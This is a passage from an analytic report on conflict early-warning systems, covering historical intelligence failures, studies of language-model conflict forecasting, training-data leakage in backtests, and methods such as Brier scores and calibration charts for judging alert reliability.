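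Brenner then argues that more data would not be enough. Governments react to each other's moves, so a forecast of what they will do, unlike a weather forecast, can change the outcome. Leaders may also refuse to believe a good warning. In 1973 the head of Israeli military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to.

The point about missing data is well supported. INSS lists 13 surprise attacks that opened wars in the twentieth century and says that every attempt at such a surprise succeeded. In 2022, by contrast, US intelligence announced that Russia was about to invade Ukraine and gave a date that was two days early. INSS suggests that the information may have come from a senior source inside the Russian leadership. If so, the warning depended on secret information, and a model without that information could not have compensated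 by analysing troop movements better.

But Brenner concludes only that surprise can't be eliminated, which would be true even if a system prevented nine surprises out of ten. His argument gives good reasons to expect some failures but doesn't help to estimate how many.

### The missiles in Cuba

Brenner uses the Cuban missile crisis to illustrate the danger of historical data. On 19 September 1962, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put long-range nuclear missiles in Cuba, but the missiles were already arriving. Brenner writes that the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days and that, without photographs, CIA analysts relied on the fact that the Soviets had never done anything like it. He says a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same error.

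The photographs matter less to the estimate than this account implies. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) shows that the flights were restricted but did not stop. After a White House meeting on 10 September, planes stayed offshore or briefly crossed central and eastern Cuba, which left the west uncovered. Recognisable missile equipment reached San Cristóbal, in the west, only on 17 and 18 September, so full coverage could hardly have changed the estimate of 19 September. It might, however, have exposed the mistake weeks before mid-October.

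The analysts did rely on precedent. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, defended them in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). Without direct evidence, they had turned to the record of Soviet foreign policy, which had been cautious throughout the Cold War. In their estimate, they called a missile base in Cuba "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

That record was wrong. The Hoover Institution essay reports that the Soviet Union had briefly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959. A US working group had suspected this, but its finding never reached the Cuba estimate. A model trained on the official record would have had the same gap, because its data would have shown no such deployment.

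Even an accurate record of no deployments would have been weak evidence. If the Soviet Union had gone ten years without sending missiles abroad, that record would have been compatible with a yearly probability of anything from 0% to 31% (the exact 95% interval, calculated as for the five coups).

About 70 Soviet ships delivered weapons and construction equipment between mid-July and early September, three to four times the total for the first half of the year. An anomaly detector would have flagged this increase, but the analysts already knew about it. They put the build-up in a familiar category, military aid to defend an ally. The anti-aircraft missiles that U-2s had photographed fitted that category, because the Soviet Union had sent the same type to other friendly countries.

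People made this error without AI, so the case is evidence of a danger in relying on precedent, whoever does it, but it can't show that a model would have done worse. Kent's analysts at least considered whether the Soviets might base missiles in Cuba, while a classifier trained on past arms shipments would have had no category for that. On the other hand, according to the Hoover Institution essay, agencies found it easier to repeat their earlier estimates than to agree on a new one. A model can update its score after every shipment without needing agencies to agree.

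One senior official, CIA director John McCone, correctly suspected that the anti-aircraft missiles were there to protect something important. He reasoned from the weapons' purpose, so he didn't need a precedent. But according to the essay, he always seemed to find signs of Soviet aggression and was often wrong. We can't tell from one correct judgement whether his method was better without knowing how many false alarms he raised.

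Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, recommends the more systematic remedy of writing down the assumptions behind a judgement and testing them. The 1962 estimate, for example, assumed that Moscow understood how angry a missile base would make the Americans. Analysts can test a model the same way by asking which past pattern its score depends on and what would make that pattern stop.

### Tracking risk without predicting the trigger

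One reply to Brenner is that a useful warning doesn't have to identify the trigger. A fire service can measure how dry a forest is without knowing which cigarette will start a fire. Similarly, probability forecasts like those in the competition Hegre and colleagues organised can show the danger of conflict, including the smaller risk that a conflict will escalate catastrophically. If that risk rises from 1% to 5%, a government may have good reason to prepare even though nobody knows how the escalation would begin.

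Israel did something like this in 1973. Its military intelligence still thought war was unlikely, but the army sent an extra armoured brigade to the Golan Heights because forces were gathering across the border, raising the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. INSS credits that reinforcement, and the earlier forward move of a reserve brigade, with saving the Golan. The army based its decision on what the enemy could do and how bad an attack would be, and the decision worked even though the forecast of the enemy's intentions was wrong.

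The same logic applied to Cuba. Kent's office considered missiles highly unlikely, but a small probability of such a serious threat could still have justified more flights over the west of the island. The flights were risky, since officials feared that losing a U-2 would cause an international crisis. They needed to weigh that risk against the danger of missing the missiles, and a reassuring estimate made that danger look smaller than it was.

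Kent warned against "worst case" estimates that list everything an enemy could do, because officials would either stop listening or panic. Similarly, a model's risk scores are useful only if they rise more before real crises than at other times.

Whether models can detect new behaviour depends on the kind of threat. Voutaz observes that conflicts often stay at a low intensity for a long time before a sudden event, and suggests that the theory of early-warning signals, which looks for statistical changes before a system shifts abruptly, might help. This is still more a hope than an established result. It is most plausible for dangers that build up in public, such as a growing protest movement or an army gathering at a border. A coup planned by a dozen officers may leave almost no trace in the data, so the risk score could stay flat until it happens.

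## Do large language models overcome the lack of past cases?

Conventional warning models learn to predict coups from past coups, of which there have been few. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text, including histories, memoirs and news reports about thousands of crises. The hope is that it needs few labelled events, or none, because its training has given it general knowledge of how governments, armies and rebels behave. Unlike a classifier, it also has no fixed list of categories, so it can read a report of an unfamiliar tactic and suggest what the tactic might be for.

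### Forecasting from a country's name

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) tested how well language models can predict conflict escalation from this general knowledge alone. The basic prompt gave two models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, only a country's name and a 30-day period. The models had to predict whether conflict deaths would exceed 130% of their recent level. The study covered 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026. Nemkova scored the models on the last 40% of each country's months, a total of 660 cases, of which 132 were escalations.

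Nemkova also compared wars that get a lot of press attention with wars that get little. There were 0.29 English-language news articles about Myanmar for each conflict event there, and 63.9 about Israel for each event there, a gap Nemkova puts at 224-fold.

The study reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect forecaster has an F1 score of 1, and the score is low if either precision or recall is low. A forecaster who always answers "yes" has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the base rate, here 20%, which gives an F1 of 0.333. The table groups the countries by articles per event: up to 2 (low), 2 to 10 (medium) and more than 10 (high).

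| Forecast | All cases | Low coverage | Medium coverage | High coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.333 | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |
| Logistic regression | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| Llama, basic prompt | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 0.333 | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
| Llama with event counts | 0.252 | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 |

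Llama predicted an escalation in all 210 low-coverage cases, so it scored the same there as a system that always answers "yes". GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 high-coverage cases, so it missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. The logistic regression did best overall. It used eleven features of the latest 30 days of data, such as the number of deaths and whether violence was rising, and did not use the country's name.

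Nemkova concludes that the language models categorise conflicts instead of forecasting them. That fits the results, but the basic prompt gave the models little to forecast from. A person who knows only that the country is Somalia and the month is March can't tell a quiet month from a dangerous one either. The regression won mostly because it had recent death tolls. Simple benchmarks built on recent violence are hard to beat, even for specialised conflict models.

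The link with news coverage is also weaker than it looks. Nemkova's country results imply that Llama answered "yes" in every case for Ukraine too, although Ukraine had the most articles of any country in the study, about 1.1 million. Llama did the same for Sudan, Haiti, Mali and Palestine, which all had medium coverage. The high-coverage group includes Poland and Belarus, which had no escalations in the test period. GPT-4o missed all five cases, but this is statistically compatible with a true recall of up to 52%.

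### Adding evidence

In a second test, Nemkova added the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months to the prompt. Both models got worse overall, and GPT-4o's F1 fell by half. Nemkova attributes this to the models being unable to identify each country's normal level of conflict, since 200 events in three months means something different in Myanmar than in South Sudan. GPT-4o did improve on Myanmar, where the counts led it to flag 5 of the country's 30 months instead of all 30, and it still caught all three escalations.

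The event counts stopped before the 30 days that the regression used, and they left out deaths, which the models had to predict. The test shows that a small amount of out-of-date information can make these two models worse, but not that language models can't use good data.

Nemkova and Indukuri gave the same models a much fuller file, with 310 cases from five countries. Llama's F1 was 0.278, below the 0.347 that always answering "yes" would have scored. The best version raised F1 to 0.379 by making the model name the main weakness in its evidence and then take a step suited to it, such as comparing sources one by one if they conflicted. Picking the weakness at random gave 0.338, and the difference was not statistically significant.

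Even the best score, 0.379, is not much use for warning. The published scores imply that the best version sent about 167 alerts, of which 44 were right. It flagged 68% of the escalations and 50% of the other cases, so an alert multiplied the odds of an escalation by only about 1.4. The same calculation gives about 1.8 for the regression that scored best in Nemkova's first study.

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o both date from 2024 and are far behind the best models of late 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current models forecast. They are better evidence that a forecast made from general knowledge alone can simply reflect a country's reputation for violence.

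### When labels are plentiful

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested models on an easier task than forecasting. The models sorted reports of past events in Nigeria and Cameroon into six types, such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. Four small general-purpose models got between 62% and 79% right. Two models that the researchers trained further on 81,104 labelled African events got between 94% and 97% right.

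The general-purpose models also tended to err in one direction. In Cameroon, Gemma 3 4B labelled 62 of 339 battles as violence against civilians but never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. Wording also affected the models' labels. Inserting "unprovoked" into reports from Nigeria changed the label in 21% of 114 trials, compared with about 4% for neutral changes. The largest effect in the study, a change in 66.7% of trials after inserting "violating human rights" into reports from Cameroon, came from only six trials.

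These errors matter for early warning because a system may use a language model to turn news into data for another model. The system could then report a rise in attacks on civilians when only the journalists' language had changed. Larger models would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the best results here came from using a large set of 81,104 labelled events, and there have been far too few coups to build a dataset of that size.

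### A war that began after training

Newer models with plenty of current news did better. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. The war began on 28 February 2026, after all five models' training had ended. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave the models earlier news for each, from a collection that grew from 158 articles to 1,787. The models then gave probabilities for 42 questions, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

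The score is 1 minus the average gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% would score 0.5.

| Subject of the questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Economic effects | 0.79 |
| Outbreak and early strikes | 0.74 |
| Crossing of thresholds, such as new countries joining | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 0.67 |
| All questions | 0.72 |

The models were better at tracing the effects of a gas shutdown on prices and importers than at judging what leaders intended. On 27 February, the day before the strikes, news reports covered both a huge American deployment and progress in talks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the deployment as too costly to reverse. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to the talks and rated it more likely that Washington would put sanctions or diplomacy first.

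The overall score of 0.72 is hard to judge, because a forecaster who answered 100% every time would have scored 0.71 if 30 of the 42 events had happened. Scoring by absolute error also rewards overconfidence, because a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely gets the best average score by answering 100%. Li, Li and Zhou warn that assertive answers can inflate the scores, and they present the work as a case study rather than a benchmark.

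A bigger limitation for early warning is that every question concerns a crisis that became a war, so the study can't show how often the models would raise false alarms.

An answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 28 February raises a further doubt. It discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline places on 3 March. Either the answer has the wrong date or later news got into the file.

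### Remembering the outcome

Researchers often test forecasting models on past events, which is called backtesting, to avoid waiting months for new ones. Backtesting has a serious weakness with language models because their training text may already describe what happened, a problem known as training-data leakage. For example, a model asked to forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine may be repeating accounts of it from the training text.

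Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that even partial leakage can distort a score. Suppose a forecast made without leakage gives a coup a 20% chance and the coup happens. The squared error is 0.8², or 0.64. If traces of the outcome in the training data pull the forecast halfway to the right answer, it becomes 60% and the error falls by three quarters, to 0.16. In general, if leakage pulls a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, only (1 − w)² of the original squared error remains.

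Under this model, leakage inflates scores most for events that surprised forecasters at the time and then received a lot of coverage. Famous surprise attacks fit both conditions, so the past cases that a warning team would most like to use for a test are the least trustworthy.

Outcomes can also leak without being in the training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of questions that had all been settled between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not have been confirmed until 2036, so the answer had to be "yes". Search engines can leak outcomes too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during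 the Covid-19 pandemic.

The obvious remedies for leakage are unreliable. One is to tell the model to use only knowledge from before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this on nine models with 470 questions and found that it does not work. Another is to check whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only events from after the cutoff, so leakage was impossible. Four of the five still looked contaminated, because a model has more legitimate knowledge about the months close to its cutoff than about later ones.

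Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in errors at the training cutoff, or comparing the model with one whose training ended earlier. Using these methods, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models whose scores had looked suspicious. A good backtest is therefore possible, but it needs one of these checks. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting a model's explanation into separate claims and checking when each one could first have been known. This would also help an analyst see where a suspicious forecast came from.

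Leakage can't explain the poor results in Nemkova's study. Some of the cases came from before the models' training cutoffs, so any leakage should have raised the models' scores.

### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting events that have not happened yet avoids the problem, and on such tests AI systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters during 2026. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments between a team of ten leading AI systems and ten professional forecasters, whose predictions are hidden from the AI systems. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better. The AI team clearly lost in the second quarter of 2025, scoring −20.03. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores of −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat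 every individual AI system in the summer.

In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with human entrants, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth.

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the institute had only extrapolated from them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the institute acknowledges the same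 weakness. The Metaculus tournaments had human competitors in the same season and gave a similar result, so the old baseline is probably not the main reason for the apparent parity.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) argues that an AI system could do well on some ForecastBench questions by copying the market price. These questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the systems receive the current price. By 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters had scored worse than that price, and none had clearly beaten it. This criticism matters more for warning, because a system would have no price to copy for a coup that nobody was betting on.

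### How unlike a rare onset these questions are

According to Metaculus, typical questions in the spring tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. People write these questions, and they choose events that already seem possible. In the second quarter of 2025, 20% of the yes-or-no questions in the Metaculus tournament ended in "yes", whereas attacks happened in only 0.1% of district-weeks in the earlier example of 200 districts. At that base rate, ten tournaments of 99 questions would include about one attack.

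An organisation could avoid depending on question writers by asking a language model about every district every week. The model would then have to distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 2% risk thousands of times, and these tournaments are much too small to test whether it can.

ForecastBench's questions based on ACLED's conflict records are closer to what a warning model has to predict. They are among its automatically generated questions, which also cover economic data, share prices and Wikipedia. AI systems do particularly well on this group, and the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that this is partly because looking up data and working out base rates helps to answer such questions. As the conflict competitions showed, those skills help much more with ongoing violence than with onsets. The institute's announcement gives no separate result for the conflict questions.

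Analysts also need conditional forecasts, such as the probability of an invasion if a neighbour mobilises its reserves. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier. The experts interviewed for it thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and a new test is under way.

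The tournament results are a good reason to use current language models in a crisis that is already in the news, where they can weigh hundreds of reports faster than any analyst. They are a much weaker reason to use the models for a quiet country where plotters have left no public trace. A model can infer from general knowledge that such a country may be prone to coups, but not that one will happen next week.

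Language models may not need many past coups to learn from, but their developers still need coups to test them on, and leakage makes tests on older coups suspect. To show a recall of at least 90%, a model would have to catch about 36 coups without a miss. If five suitable coups happened each year after the model's training cutoff, the test would take more than seven years, and developers would have replaced the model long before then.

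## How can an organisation measure whether its alerts deserve trust?

A warning team can't wait seven years to see whether its model catches 36 coups, so it has to learn as much as it can from the forecasts it already makes. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that most intelligence organisations don't track their own accuracy. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) explains that this is partly because analysts seldom state probabilities as numbers and organisations don't routinely record what happened afterwards. A warning model removes the first obstacle because its scores are numbers, but somebody still has to record the outcomes.

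### Writing the question down first

A sound test starts with a written definition of the event and the warning period, which the team fixes before anyone sees a result. "Unrest in the north" is too vague, but "an attack that kills at least one person in the district within 30 days of the alert" is usable if the team also names the source it will use to confirm whether the attack happened. The definition should also cover how to count consecutive alerts about the same district and how to treat unclear cases.

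Cases with unclear outcomes are common. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. About 20% of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the forecast had not defined the event precisely enough, so they had to leave these out. When they included them with partial marks, the average error rose by about a fifth. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) warn in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* that dropping borderline cases makes a model look more accurate than it is, since those cases are often the hardest to get right.

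The team also has to wait until each warning period is over. In *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI forecasts government policy, a new law is visible as soon as it passes, but a bill counts as failed only when the legislature adjourns, up to two years later. Similarly, if a system sends 60 attack alerts with a 90-day warning period and five are followed by attacks in the first month, only those five are settled. Precision at that point would be a meaningless 100%, because no alert could have been counted as false yet.

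### Keeping the future out of the test

The developer trains the model on data up to a certain date, tests it on a later period, then moves the date forward and repeats. Schincariol did this for each of his four six-month tests, so the forecasts for January to June 2022 used no data from after December 2021.

Splitting the cases at random is easier but inflates the scores. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) measured the effect on a model that predicts which lines of software programmers will remove. The score was the share of pairs of lines that the model put in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.83 when files were split between training and test data, but 0.72 when it was tested forward in time. Lines that a programmer adds together tend to be kept or removed together, and the first split put some of them on each side. A conflict-warning model would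 have the same problem if two districts in the same war were split between training and test data.

Even when training and test data are split by date, information can leak across the boundary. If an indicator is an average over the past 60 days, the first test cases share most of their data with the last training cases. In his stock study, Singh left a gap of 140 trading days between the two periods, although his calculations required only 87.

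Late reports, such as those in the ACLED files, and revisions are both reasons to test a model on the data as they stood at the time. UCDP publishes provisional conflict events every month, but the final annual data omit some of these events and add others. In the competition that Hegre and colleagues organised, the tests on past years used final data, while the live forecasts used provisional data for early 2024. A model can therefore look better in the historical tests than it will in use. In a severe case from economics, an American index of leading indicators improved forecasts of industrial production when economists tested it on revised figures, but the benefit disappeared when they used the figures that forecasters had at the time.

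Systems that search the web need their own dated archive. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions each and found that later information got through often enough to inflate forecasting scores substantially.

Repeated tuning is harder to spot because each step looks reasonable. Suppose a developer tests 40 versions of a model, each with a true recall of 50%, on a period with ten onsets. Any one version has only a 5.5% chance of catching at least eight. If the versions make independent mistakes, there is an 89% chance that at least one will catch eight or more, and the developer will naturally report that one. Real versions resemble each other, so the effect is smaller but still present. The remedy is to reserve a final test period that the developer uses only once.

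Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers that predicted civil war and shared their code and data. Four contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed a clear advantage for complex machine learning over logistic regression. One had filled gaps in the training and test data together, and another had used indicators that were stand-ins for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in ROC area fell from 0.14 to 0.01. All four papers had appeared in leading journals, so results need checking even when they come from a reputable source.

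### Simple rules, onsets and unfamiliar places

A system's score means little until the team compares it with the score of a simple rule such as "same as last month". The comparison is fair only if the system and the rule produce the same number of alerts. The team also has to score onsets of violence separately from continuing violence, or ongoing wars will determine the result, as they did in the VIEWS competitions.

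HCSS's *Catching the trigger including automated event data in interstate conflict prediction* shows why alerts about the onset of conflict should be scored separately from alerts about escalation. Its models of military disputes between states showed some ability to separate disputes by how far they escalated, but HCSS judged the onset models unfit for early warning "in any capacity". A single combined score could have hidden that. For onsets, the team should test only places that have been quiet for, say, a year. It should also compare its alerts with a stronger baseline than "same as last month", such as sending alerts for the quiet districts closest to recent fighting.

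Tests of whether a model can predict the onset of conflict usually cover few cases. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined a model with a reported area under the ROC curve of 0.85, which its developers had tested on only 11 civil war onsets. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model did not perform significantly better than any of the four models it was compared with in the original paper.

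A developer can imitate new behaviour by removing a whole region or event type from the training data and testing the model on it. For example, a model might be trained on every kind of violence except coups and then tested on coups. The study of software lines got its lowest scores when it held out whole projects, and it notes that such a split tests something different, namely how well a model transfers to places absent from its training data. This is often what a warning team needs to know. The result will still overstate how well the model handles new behaviour, because the developer knew about coups when choosing the indicators.

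An organisation should report results for each period as well as the average. In one of Singh's five test periods, the ten-day model had an ROC area of 0.137, which means it ranked the stocks nearly backwards, but its average over all five was 0.619. A check for unusual inputs would not have caught the bad period, because the inputs had shifted less than in another period where the model worked.

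### The Brier score

The Brier score is the usual measure for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Here is an invented system that made 100 forecasts, of which 10 were followed by an attack:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Attacks | Observed frequency |
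|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The squared errors add up to 7.6, so the Brier score is 0.076. That number alone doesn't tell the team what to fix, but it splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A forecaster who says 10% every time would get the same score.

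Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies are from the base rate. It is the average of the squared gaps, weighted by each group's share of the forecasts. Here it is 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.1)² + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.0225.

Calibration error instead uses the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, which gives 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.025)² + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.0085. The total is 0.09 − 0.0225 + 0.0085 = 0.076, as before.

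This system separates dangerous cases from safe ones fairly well but overstates the danger in both groups. If it had given probabilities of 2.5% and 40%, the score would have been 0.0675. Adjusting the probabilities like this can often fix poor calibration, but poor resolution is much harder to fix because the model lacks the information to tell the cases apart.

Mandel and Barnes got 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074 for the Canadian forecasts. The analysts discriminated very well but were too cautious, and making their probabilities more extreme cut the calibration error from 0.016 to about 0.002. This probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because Mandel and Barnes chose the adjustment using the same forecasts.

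The score of 0.074 should not be used as a target for a warning model, because scores depend on how often the events happen. An uncertainty of 0.240 means that the events happened about 40% or 60% of the time. In the earlier example of 200 districts, where attacks happened in 0.1% of district-weeks, a system that always forecast 0% would score 0.001. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned about "apple-orange comparisons" in response to the Canadian results.

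The Brier score is also insensitive when events are rare. The district model caught nine attacks out of ten, but even with perfect calibration it would score about 0.00093, only slightly better than the 0.00100 for a constant forecast of the base rate. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* had the same problem with its neural network, which clearly beat a no-change forecast on other measures but not consistently on the Brier score. Warning teams should therefore report precision and recall alongside the Brier score.

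### Reading a calibration chart

A calibration chart plots the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. Well-calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. Events happened less often than predicted at points below the diagonal and more often at points above it.

Drawing the chart requires sorting the forecasts into groups, and the choice of groups can greatly change the result. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) charted rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 86 forecasts per method. For one method, dividing the probability scale into 9, 10 or 11 groups gave three drastically different charts. The chart with 10 groups had a sharp spike at about 25%, where there were few forecasts.

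Warning models produce few high-probability forecasts, yet these are the scores analysts most want to interpret. If a model gives five forecasts of 80% and only two of the events occur, the observed rate is 40%, but a perfectly calibrated model would do that badly or worse about 6% of the time. If only 20 events followed 50 such forecasts, chance would no longer be a credible explanation for the gap.

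Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend letting an algorithm choose the groups. It merges neighbouring forecasts until the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. They also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a well-calibrated model's points could fall from it by chance, and print the number of forecasts underneath. A point inside the band is weak evidence of a fault and, if the band is wide, also weak evidence of good calibration. The band assumes independent cases, so it is too narrow for weekly forecasts about the same crisis.

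The bottom of the chart should also be shown enlarged. If the alert threshold is 2%, a true risk of 1% falls below it and one of 4% falls above it, but the difference is too small to see on the full chart.

### Trial running

Even a careful historical test is unreliable if the developer has let in information from after the date of the alert. A trial run on live data rules this out, as the live forecasting tournaments do, because the outcomes haven't happened yet. The system issues timestamped alerts, nobody acts on them, and the team scores all of them later. The team has to wait for the outcomes, but a trial run also exposes practical faults, such as a data feed that arrives three days late.

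The team can estimate the false-alarm rate sooner than recall. Ten weeks of monitoring 200 districts gives 2,000 district-weeks, which is plenty for the false-alarm rate, but at the earlier base rate they would include about two attacks. Within months, the team could reject a system that floods analysts with alerts, but it might still know almost nothing about the system's recall. The team also needs a rule for trial alerts that look credible and serious. The sensible rule is to let a duty officer act and to mark the case in the record.

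Pedersen (2026), in *CERES*, describes a food-crisis warning system that makes this commitment publicly. Every week since March 2026, CERES has estimated the probability that each of 43 countries will have a food crisis within 90 days. The outcomes come from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), an international scale on which Phase 3 is a crisis and Phase 5 is famine. Each forecast goes into a public ledger with a timestamp, and Pedersen promises never to edit or remove one. He also set minimum sample sizes in advance, including 100 forecasts for a Brier score, 10 severe crises for recall and 500 forecasts for a calibration chart.

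This is better than most organisations manage, but 500 forecasts provide less evidence than the number suggests. CERES issues 43 a week, so it reaches 500 in 12 weeks, mostly with forecasts for the same countries over overlapping periods.

Pedersen also ran the model on four historical crises, in Somalia, South Sudan, Ethiopia and Yemen, and it gave its highest alert for all four. He says this is no evidence of predictive skill, because he chose the model's weights knowing about these events. All four places were already at Phase 3 or 4. The check included no cases without a crisis, so a system that always forecast 100% would have scored perfectly. The paper also compares the model with a constant forecast of 65%, but it gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.2275, when the correct score for four cases that all happened is 0.1225.

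Pedersen founded the company that runs CERES and sells subscriptions to it, and he alone set the weights, picked the historical cases and designed the evaluation. The public ledger is a good safeguard because outsiders can score the forecasts themselves, though they would need to check how outcomes are labelled. An outcome counts as "no crisis" unless the IPC reports Phase 3 or worse within 30 days of the end of the forecast period, but the IPC typically assesses a country only every three to six months. An alert about a real crisis would therefore count as a false alarm if the IPC made no timely assessment, and "unknown" would be a better label in such cases.

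The first Brier score for CERES was planned for June 2026, but no scores appear to have been published by early December. Until they are, CERES is a good example of how to set up a test, but it can't be said to have passed one.

### When people act on the alerts

Once an organisation acts on alerts, the outcomes no longer measure the model's skill neutrally, because the response can change them. CERES largely avoids this problem because it has no direct link to any aid budget.

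For example, a system might issue 100 alerts, 30 of which would be followed by an attack if nobody responded. Police and troops respond and prevent 20 of those attacks. Another 10 attacks happen without an alert.

| | Without a response | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by an attack | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Precision | 30% | 10% |
| Attacks with an alert beforehand | 30 of 40 | 10 of 20 |
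| Recall | 75% | 50% |

This is the warning paradox, in which a correct warning leads to action that stops the event and so looks false afterwards. More effective responses therefore make the model appear less accurate. Retraining adds to the problem because the 20 prevented attacks go into the data as quiet cases, and the model learns to treat their warning signs as harmless. Responses can also make the model appear more accurate than it is. If an alert leads to a raid on a village, and the raid provokes the predicted clash, the record will show a hit.

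The paradox also gives teams a convenient excuse. Any apparent false alarm could be a disaster that somebody averted, so a team that is free to claim this every time can never be shown to be wrong.

Selective labels are a separate problem, because a plot, unlike an outbreak of war, may come to light only if somebody investigates. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 groups and sends alerts about 50. Investigators find plots in 10 of those 50 and don't look at the other 950. The measured recall is 100%, because the only known plots are in groups the system flagged.

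None of the remedies is complete, but together they help:

- Staff record what they did about each alert, and when. Evaluators can then score the alerts that led to no action separately. Those are probably the weaker alerts, so their precision is likely to understate the model's.
- Investigators check a random sample of cases without alerts. If they examined 95 of the 950 groups and found one plot, the best estimate would be 10 missed plots, and recall would fall from 100% to 50%. The uncertainty is large, since one plot in 95 is compatible with anything from 1 to about 54 missed plots. Sampling more heavily just below the alert threshold helps, if the evaluators correct for it afterwards.
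- Evaluators judge intermediate signs, such as a weapons cache, a captured order or troops moving to their starting positions. The team has to list these signs in advance, and the person judging them shouldn't know the model's score.

Intermediate signs, such as preparations for an attack, can show that a forecast was sound even if the predicted event did not happen. The model in *The Currents of Conflict* gave false alarms in north-eastern Nigeria when the armed group Boko Haram retreated in 2015, and the paper argues that the long-term risk there had never gone away. That may well be right, but the argument relies partly on the model's own estimate of the risk. Independent evidence that fighters were still preparing attacks would be more convincing.

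### The track-record sheet

Analysts need the results of all this on a single page that they can open next to an alert. This is how it might look for the 200-district system after a year of live use, with invented details:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event and warning period | Attack with at least one death in the district within 7 days |
| Evidence | Live alerts over 50 weeks, 10,000 district-weeks, all warning periods closed |
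| Base rate | 10 attacks, or 1 in 1,000 district-weeks |
| Precision | 9 of 109 alerts, 8% (95% interval 4% to 15%) |
| Recall | 9 of 10 attacks (about 55% to nearly 100%) |
| False-alarm rate and likelihood ratio | 1%; an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by about 90 |
| Onsets only | 2 of 3 caught (9% to 99%) |
| Simple rule with as many alerts | 7 of 10 attacks, none of the 3 onsets |
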